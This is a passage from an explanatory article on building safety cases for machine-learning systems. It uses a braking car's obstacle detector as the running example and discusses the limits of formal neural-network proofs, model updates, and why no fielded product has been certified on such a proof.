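A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers usually build it from claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts formal methods as one of seven families of evidence.

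For the braking car, the top claim might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle on a dry road at up to 20 m/s. A proof about the detector would support one row of the argument:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network detects the obstacle in every image in a set X | Proof from a network verifier |
| The proof is correct | Qualification of the verifier, or a separate proof checker |
| The network on the car behaves like the one in the proof | Limit on rounding error, tests on the car's computer |
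| X contains the images that the camera will record | Real images taken at known distances |
| The brakes deliver 8 m/s² | Measurements |
| The car notices when the road is no longer dry | Tests of the monitor |
| Avoiding a collision ahead is the right requirement | Hazard analysis and expert review |

The second row is harder to satisfy than it looks, because eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave wrong answers. A proof checker would help because engineers could qualify that small program instead of a large verifier that changes every year. The fourth row is the weakest for any network that uses a camera.

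If engineers are 99% sure of each of the six rows below the proof, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 6%. A better verifier would not lower this chance much, because most of the doubt comes from other rows. The proof can't make the whole argument stronger than its assumptions, but it is still worth having if the alternative is to estimate the first row from tests.

Engineers of critical software sometimes argue that a program may be free of faults, and Littlewood and Strigini treat a proof as support for that possibility. Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real-world task, because failures are so easy to find, and they recommend statistical guarantees instead. A network can still be free of one narrowly defined fault, as the ACAS Xu networks are for φ3, so a safety case should claim only the absence of that fault.

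Updates are also a problem. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that an outside company can change without notice. The owner of such a system could be left with a safety case for a network that is no longer running.

### Is any such product in service?

As far as the public record shows, no product in service was approved as safe on the basis of a formal proof about its neural network, though a manufacturer could have used such a proof privately. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers verify are not the ones that aircraft carry. The bearing study was a demonstration, and the FAA's agreement with Collins concerned a cruise-altitude adviser whose performance evidence came from tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025, but an approval would not mean that EASA had relied on a proof.

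Cofer's comparison of possible aviation uses suggests why. Some networks are small enough to verify, such as those for collision avoidance or fuel measurement, but engineers already have conventional methods for these tasks and use the networks only to save memory or computing time. They can avoid the certification problem by keeping the old methods. They need learning most for vision, where the networks are huge and nobody can write the requirements in terms of pixels.
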